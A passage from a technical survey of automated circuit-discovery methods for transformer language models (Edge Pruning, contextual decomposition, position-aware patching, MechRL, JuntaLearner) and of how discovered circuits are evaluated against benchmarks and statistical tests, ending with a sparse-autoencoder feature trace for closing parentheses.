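where $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask value of 1 keeps the edge and a value of 0 removes it. Subnetwork Probing uses the same mixture for whole components, but Edge Pruning can keep a head's connection to one MLP and remove its connection to another.

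Training reduces the circuit's KL divergence from the full model, while a second term pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The masks should end training close to 0 or 1, because rounding a value of 0.5 could change the circuit's behaviour a lot. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore compute each mask by adding random noise to a trainable number, squashing the result into the range 0 to 1, stretching that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clipping it back to between 0 and 1. Many masks then land exactly on 0 or 1, but gradient descent can still adjust them. The method uses a lot of memory because every component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping a running total.

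The main comparison used IOI sentences built from 30 templates. The circuits kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges, and each method ran on one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

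Edge Pruning's time barely rises because the number of training steps stays the same. Its circuits also stayed faithful at smaller sizes, and one with 1.2% of the edges matched an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The advantage was much smaller when the IOI sentences all came from one template. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate examples for finding and testing circuits, which earlier studies had not done, so these results are unlikely to come from overfitting. They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP but not with EAP-IG. Using zero ablation, they also recovered the circuits of the two tracr models perfectly, as ACDC does.

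Edge Pruning can also handle much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts that begin with an instruction and another for prompts that begin with three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
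|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared edges suggest that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Although each circuit's accuracy was similar to the full model's, it gave the same answer as the model only about 90% of the time on its own kind of prompt. There was no competing method at this scale, and a circuit of a thousand edges is still hard to interpret.

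### Splitting activations into two parts

Contextual decomposition needs neither gradients nor training. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to transformers from earlier work on other networks. To measure how one head affects another, the method splits the first head's output into the sum of a relevant part $\beta$ and an irrelevant part $\gamma$. The relevant part is often the output's deviation from its average. The method then carries both parts forward through the network using fixed rules.

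A linear layer multiplies each part by $W$ and divides its bias $b$ between them in proportion to their sizes:

$$\beta_{\text{out}} = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b, \qquad \gamma_{\text{out}} = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b .$$

For example, if $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, $W = 2$ and $b = 3$, the two products are 4 and 2. The bias splits into 2 and 1, so the outputs are 6 and 3, which add up to the correct total of 9.

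Attention is harder because it multiplies a query by a key, and each has two parts. The product contains four terms:

$$(\beta_k + \gamma_k)(\beta_q + \gamma_q) = \beta_k\beta_q + \beta_k\gamma_q + \gamma_k\beta_q + \gamma_k\gamma_q .$$

Only $\beta_k\beta_q$ counts as relevant, even though two of the other three terms also contain a relevant part. The relevant and irrelevant parts always add up to the real activation, and Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation. But how to divide the mixed terms is a choice, and a different rule would give different scores.

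On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, the circuits that Hsu and colleagues found matched the known ones with an average ROC area of 0.97. This score is for finding attention heads, so it isn't comparable with ACDC's edge scores in the last section. Their method took seconds to run, while ACDC took hours. EAP was about as fast as their method but scored slightly lower on IOI and Greater-Than. Their circuits also reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than those of ACDC or EAP. Because the method is so fast, they could also score each head separately at each token position.

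### Circuits that differ by token position

Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two problems with this. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another totals 0 and ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. An edge that matters a lot at one token can also rank below one that matters slightly at many. When they ranked edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small with and without cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different samples of the data.

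Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores every edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which an attention head moves information between positions. In "My dog (a beagle", a head might copy a value vector from "(" to "beagle". PEAP replaces that value vector with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output at "beagle", and multiplies the change in the output by the gradient there. It does the same for keys and queries. PEAP therefore calculates the change in the head's output exactly and estimates only the effect on the rest of the network.

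Combining scores from prompts of different lengths also requires matching positions across the prompts. Haklay and colleagues label spans of text by their role. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and the method treats each as a single position. When a language model wrote and applied the labels, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from labels written by people.

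On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits were as faithful as EAP's with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit without positions must include each edge at every token. The comparison was also with plain EAP, the weakest gradient method in Hanna and colleagues' tests. Still, the result shows that an edge is often needed at only a few tokens, which makes the circuit easier to interpret.

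### A search policy that transfers to new behaviours

All these methods start from scratch for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single policy, a small network that decides which edges to remove next. At each step the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward for a step is the resulting change in

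$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda\max(0,\ \tau - f),$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left out of $K$ candidates, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness, $\tau$ is a target, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The policy therefore gains by removing edges until faithfulness falls below the target, after which it pays a large penalty.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then applied it without further training to seven other behaviours. The policy's circuit for gendered pronouns had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. Its circuit for simple syllogisms was worse, with 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. After 80 iterations of extra training on syllogisms, the circuit shrank to 290 edges and its faithfulness rose to 0.92. Policies trained from random weights for 200 iterations kept 1.3 to 3.3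 times as many edges as the pretrained policy did after 80, so some skill at pruning seems to transfer.

The policy compares less favourably with existing methods. Khadka ran ACDC and EAP-IG on the same graph and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Each cell below gives the number of edges, with the faithfulness in brackets. The policy had the extra training for the last three behaviours.

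| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Opposite syllogisms | 155 (0.92) | 2,000 (0.90) | 700 (0.94) |
| Country–capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

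ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The exception was naming a country's capital, where the faithfulness of ACDC's circuits never rose above 0.72. The policy's circuits are often somewhat more faithful than the target requires, which may partly explain their larger size.

Using the policy takes about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC. But the extra training adds about 40,000 runs for each new behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka says the policy saves no computation overall.

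The policy also depends on EAP-IG, which first reduces the graph from about 32,000 edges to 3,000. Khadka had to leave out induction because its circuit in GPT-2 Small is so spread out that the policy would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

### Finding circuits without corrupted prompts

Corrupted prompts take effort to write, and the choice of prompt can change which circuit is found. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, starts from 100 examples of a task, each with five paraphrases. For each example, it computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over the five paraphrases, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel out.

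The method then treats one layer's attention heads, or one layer's MLP, as a block and stacks the 100 average gradients of the block's weights into a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds a small set of perpendicular directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head gets a high score if its weights make up a large share of these directions and if the gradients for the whole block point in a consistent direction across examples.

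Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They compared it with EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence, which are stronger gradient baselines than Bhaskar or Haklay used. The new method did about as well as these three, and slightly better on some tasks when the circuit had ten heads or fewer. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head reference circuit, but so did EAP-IG's.

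The benefit is therefore convenience rather than accuracy, and the convenience is limited because the researcher usually still has to choose a specific wrong answer for the loss to compare with the right one. The method ranks heads and MLP matrices rather than edges, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with ACDC or Edge Pruning.

The decomposition is useful for comparing tasks because the same head can have similar directions in several of them. Zhang and colleagues found that nine components, most in the first three layers, helped with all twelve tasks.

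### Heads that hide one another

The redundant heads in the last section both send their signal all the time. Real models also have backup heads, which become active only when another head fails. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, the "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. If a researcher ablates them, backups take over and the prediction hardly changes. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for patching the name movers and 0.74 for patching the backups, which wrongly ranks the backups above the name movers.

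Their remedy is to hold some later components, which they call witnesses, at their clean values while patching. A backup is inactive on the clean prompt, so holding it at its clean value keeps it from taking over. With witnesses, the effect of the name movers rose to 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups. Witnesses don't help with two heads that are always active, because the second head's clean value already includes the signal. A researcher has to patch both of those heads together.

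Nobody can test every set of heads, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train JuntaLearner to find useful sets. It gives each head an adjustable score, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the $k$ heads with the highest results. It patches those heads at the same time, with or without witnesses, and measures how much performance drops. Gradient descent then raises the scores of heads in damaging sets. The value of $k$ starts large and shrinks during training, which helps separate the heads that matter from those that were merely in the same set.

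The tests covered five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much removing a circuit damaged performance on its task, and that damage minus the average damage to other tasks. The table's averages give more weight to small circuits, and higher is better throughout. The rows for single-head patching, EAP and EAP-IG use rankings of heads by signed score, which worked better on average than rankings by absolute value.

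| Method | Faithfulness | Damage when removed | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution also learns a ranking, but trains by patching everything outside the circuit. The baselines here are the strongest set in any of these studies. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner beats the simplest of them, ordinary single-head patching, by no more than 0.01 on every measure. Its larger lead in the top row comes from choosing the settings that scored best on each task. EAP-IG does worse than EAP here, the reverse of what Hanna and colleagues found for edges, so the benefit of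 averaging gradients seems to depend on the test.

JuntaLearner saves time on a large model because its running time doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching.

Holding witnesses mattered less than patching heads in sets. Starting with large sets improved all three measures on all three models, compared with training on one head at a time. Holding every available witness worsened all three measures on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but lowered the other two measures.

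## How can we tell whether a discovered circuit is right?

Trained language models don't come with a known correct circuit to check a discovered one against. Researchers can compare a new circuit with one found by hand, but both can be wrong. On the Docstring task, ACDC's circuit closely matched the one found by hand, and both favoured a wrong answer. Researchers can instead judge a circuit by how the model behaves with and without it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, proposed three criteria for the IOI circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, so that the rest of the model can't do the task when the circuit is ablated. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

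These criteria can conflict. In the earlier example with two redundant heads, a circuit with one head is faithful and minimal but incomplete. Adding the second head makes the circuit complete but no longer minimal, because removing either head alone leaves the prediction unchanged.

Researchers often measure faithfulness on a scale between the fully ablated model and the intact one:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

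Here $m$ is usually the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. In the made-up parenthesis example, the logit difference was 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If ablation uses values from the corrupted prompt, $m(\varnothing)$ is −2. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 then scores

$$\frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75 .$$

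The score can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads that make ")" less likely might reach a logit difference of 5.5, for a score of 1.25, but it would be a worse description of the model than one that scores 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit made of features, probably because it lacked many features with a negative effect.

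### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated the model in the same way. It then rescored the IOI circuit with different ablation choices. The original study had reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when the outputs of nodes outside it were replaced with averages computed separately for each token position.

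Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and the median went well over 100%. This is surprising because edge ablation removes more, including any connections between the circuit's own nodes that aren't part of the circuit. Those connections presumably lowered the logit difference on balance. Using corrupted values instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions lowered it too. The IOI circuit consists of edges at specific positions, so Miller and colleagues think it should be tested by ablating edges at specific positions, the setting that gave the score well over 100%.

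A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The IOI circuit's scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so it can match the model on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

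The ablation method also partly determines the task. In every IOI prompt, the next word should be a name. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the circuit has to include the components that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word. Mean ablation preserves it, so the circuit only has to include the components needed to predict the right name.

This changes how we should interpret ACDC's worst results, which were on the two compiled tracr models. The reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but ACDC had searched with corrupted values. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed with corrupted values as the reference, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. The versions of SP and HISP that they had adapted to edges did too.

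### Networks trained to have a known circuit

Compiled models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic networks, trained to implement circuits chosen in advance. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 for short programs and one for a simplified version of IOI.

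The training uses pairs of inputs, $b$ and $s$. The program runs on $b$, but with one of its variables set to the value it would have on $s$. The network also runs on $b$, with the matching head or MLP overwritten by its value on $s$. Training penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's. With this penalty alone, a head outside the intended circuit could still contribute to the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also overwrite components that match nothing in the program and penalise any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until both tests succeeded on every validation example.

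On these 16 networks, ACDC scored significantly higher than SP, an edge version of SP, and EAP, but not EAP-IG. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found ACDC and SP about equal, but here the difference was clear ($p \approx 0.0004$). However, the networks had very small gradients, perhaps because of how long they were trained, and this may put SP and EAP at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one algorithm. With zero ablation, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output, so the ground-truth circuits may not be entirely correct.

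### A common benchmark for larger models

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, split into easy and hard sets. Not every model can do every task, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

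A method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.25, CPR would be 1.25 and CMD would be 0.25.

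The table gives CMD for some of the methods and tasks, except in the first column of numbers. That column gives the area under the ROC curve (higher is better) for finding the true edges in a network trained on IOI with InterpBench's method.

| Method | Known circuit (ROC area) | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
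| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |

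EAP-IG does best on average, but its average CMD across the 11 combinations is only slightly better than plain EAP's (0.07 versus 0.08). Circuits made of nodes do badly, partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues didn't test ACDC or Edge Pruning.

The methods that find the most faithful circuits aren't always the best at finding the true edges. EAP with averages beats EAP-IG on the known circuit, although its circuits are usually less faithful elsewhere. Patching every edge individually does worse than chance on the known circuit, although it scores best on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The known circuit comes from only one small network, but this is the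 only part of the benchmark that checks whether the edges are right.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered the circuit-finding track. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and from a version of Edge Pruning that started with EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with EAP-IG's 1.85. These circuits do the task far more strongly than the model does, so they can't also have a low CMD. Another team's changes included repeatedly resampling the data and discarding edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD on IOI was 0.01 to 0.04 across the four models, about the same as EAP-IG's, which leaves little room for improvement on IOI by this measure. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with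 EAP-IG's 0.14.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

We can't tell from a score of 0.87 whether the missing part matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the criteria for judging a circuit into pass-or-fail tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the full model's. If it is, the circuit missed something.

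The minimality test compares each edge of the circuit with an example of an unnecessary edge. For this comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added edges, and record how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit fails the test if removing it changes the score by no more than that amount.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
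|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled tracr models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. It measures how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly weaker would fail. The independence failures are more serious, because they mean the model retains some information about the task after losing the circuit. Still, Shi and colleagues found that all these circuits were far from random subgraphs. For two of them, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

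### Do circuits recur across prompts, and only for their own task?

A circuit is usually an average over many prompts and might describe none of them well. The circuit might also consist of parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including IOI, addition and ARC, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

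They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal calculated by different rules. They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and MLP layers.

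| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median), EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task. Ablating the addition circuit found by EAP-IG hurts performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

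The lack of specificity comes largely from whole MLP layers. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Every task probably needs most of the MLPs, which would explain why ablating them damages everything. The JuntaLearner circuits in the last section, which contained only attention heads, were much more specific. Li and Subramani treated circuits as sets of nodes, so they couldn't detect a task-specific edge between two shared layers.

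Their results on circuit overlap are harder to dismiss. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

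Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked what happens when a dataset contains prompts that the model handles in different ways. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and "entity binding" prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and ask what is in one of them. They then used EAP-IG to find a single circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1 8B, using 5% of the edges.

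| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit is faithful on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. EAP-IG had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and the faithfulness score didn't show it. Llama-3.1 8B has about a million edges in this graph, so a circuit with 5% of them is large enough to contain both mechanisms.

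The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words, and found a circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one of the larger drops, Qwen2.5-7B's entity binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

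Only the seven pairs are strong evidence of different mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, the harder variant may use everything the easier one uses, plus something more.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. For each prompt, their implementation scores every edge and marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It compresses these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers. An existing method then finds a circuit for each group.

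The method separated tasks well. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2 Small, it produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. It was less successful at separating variants of the same task, even though Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, most prompts landed in a group dominated by their own variant. The resulting circuits showed a clear split between the variants in four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a split in two of the pairs. For the other pairs, the method didn't consistently find more structure than random grouping.

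### Can a circuit be useful if it isn't unique?

Redundancy lets many circuits fit the same model. If $n$ heads all send the same signal and any one of them is enough, there are $n$ minimal circuits and $2^n - 1$ faithful ones. With five heads, there are 5 minimal circuits and 31 faithful ones. According to Rai and colleagues, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Xi Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in real language models.

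A circuit arguably doesn't have to be unique, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the model. Gupta and colleagues describe such predictions as the central evidence in many circuit studies, and treat faithfulness as a weaker version of the same test. This standard is reasonable, but the redundant heads make it harder to meet than it sounds. The table gives the probability of ")" in the earlier example after different ablations.

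| Intervention | Full model | Circuit with head A | Circuit with head B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ablate A | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ablate B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Ablate both | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

All three circuits have perfect faithfulness, but the two smaller ones make contradictory predictions, and each is wrong about one ablation. Only the circuit with both heads predicts every ablation correctly. Completeness therefore matters more than minimality if the goal is correct prediction.

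The published circuits meet this standard less well than their faithfulness scores suggest. If the IOI circuit were complete, ablating it should remove the model's information about the task, but the independence test shows that it doesn't. If the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP layers described how models do particular tasks, ablating one should mainly damage its own task, but it doesn't. Neuron circuits pass that test for most tasks, although ablating the one for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Predictions also often fail on new variants of the same task. The reply therefore works for circuits that researchers have tested on the kinds of interventions and prompts they want to make predictions about.

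*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that makes broader testing easier by running six checks on a circuit. Two measure different kinds of faithfulness. The other four measure whether the circuit recurs in new samples, holds up when the prompts change, outperforms random subgraphs of the same size, and transfers to a related task. None of the six involves ablating the circuit's own parts in the full model, a test that the two single-head circuits would fail.

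## Which features lead a model to predict a closing parenthesis?

Most of the parenthesis examples so far have been hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues traced a real one in Pythia-70M, using the features of their sparse autoencoders instead of heads and MLP layers. They picked a feature that makes ")" more likely and worked backwards through the model, looking for the features in each layer that activate it.

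### A feature for text inside parentheses

Pythia-70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, each with its own dictionary of residual stream features. The target was layer 5's feature 2027, which is active on tokens inside parentheses.

Because layer 5 is the last layer, we can estimate how this feature affects the prediction from the weights alone. If $f$ is the feature's direction, $c$ its strength and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the feature adds

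$$c\,W_U f$$

to the logits, apart from the final normalisation. The tokens with the largest entries in $W_U f$ are all variants of the closing parenthesis.

This check was useful because the automatic descriptions of features did badly in the last layer. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw only text on which each feature was active, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output.

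### Working backwards through the layers

The search for what activates the target has four steps:

1. Find the target's highest activation, $M$, across a dataset.
2. Sample 20 contexts in which its activation is between $M/2$ and $M$.
3. Ablate one feature in the previous layer, rerun the model on these contexts, and record how much the target's activation falls. Do the same for every other feature in that layer.
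4. Keep the features that cause the largest falls, and treat each of them as a new target.

According to the post announcing the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the method keeps three features per target. The tree therefore has at most three features in layer 4, nine in layer 3, and so on down to 243 in layer 0.

The ablation removes just enough of a feature's direction to switch the feature off. A feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(f^{\top}x + b)$, where $f$ has length 1 and the bias $b$ is negative in practice. Suppose $b = -1$ and $f^{\top}x = 4$, so the activation is 3. Subtracting $3f$ from $x$ lowers $f^{\top}x$ to 1, where the activation reaches zero. Deleting the direction completely would mean subtracting $4f$.

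Here is a made-up example of step 3, with four features from layer 4.

| Feature ablated | Target's average activation | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| Open parenthesis | 3 | 7 |
| Acronym | 6 | 4 |
| Date | 8 | 2 |
| Plural noun | 10 | 0 |

The search would keep the first three. But the averages don't show how a feature's effect varies between contexts. The date feature might cause a fall of 10 in the four contexts that contain a date and none in the other 16, which also averages 2. A feature that is essential in a few contexts can therefore rank below one that helps slightly in all of them.

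### The features in the tree

Cunningham and colleagues describe the earlier layers as detecting text that comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases. In a follow-up post, Logan Riggs, a co-author, describes a feature that is active on acronyms that come after "(". Ablating the previous layer's feature for acronyms or its feature for "(" weakens this feature. This is a simple form of composition, in which two general features in one layer produce a more specific one in the next.

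Many connections are less interesting. Riggs notes that the most important previous-layer input to a feature is sometimes the same feature, carried forward by the residual stream. We can identify these cases by cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Two features can be related even if the tree has no edge between them. For example, the tree doesn't connect a feature for "(" in layer 0 to another in layer 1, although their cosine similarity is 0.8. The search follows only the few features that matter most to each target, so it can leave out a connection like this.

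The tree also describes only strong activations of the target. Weak activations of a feature can have a different meaning. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is strongly active on apostrophes but weakly active on some other punctuation. If feature 2027 is similar, its weak activations may have causes that the tree doesn't show.

### How the search differs from ACDC

Both ACDC and this search start at the end of the model, remove things one at a time and see what changes. ACDC measures the change in the model's prediction, while this search measures the change in one feature. ACDC also leaves out each edge it removes for the rest of the search. Here every ablation starts from the intact model, so the order of the tests can't affect the result.

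A bigger difference is that we can run an ACDC circuit. The feature tree ranks individual effects, and Cunningham and colleagues report no test of whether its features are enough to activate the target or produce ")".

They did use ACDC itself in the same paper, but on the IOI task in the larger Pythia-410M. They patched in feature strengths from a version of the sentence with one name changed, and measured the KL divergence from the model's predictions for that version. ACDC ranked the features so that each additional patch usually brought the predictions closer. It treated each feature's effect on the output as separate, so the ranking showed no connections between features. Reaching a given divergence took fewer patches with these features than with the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way of splitting vectors into perpendicular directions.

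### What is missing from the tree

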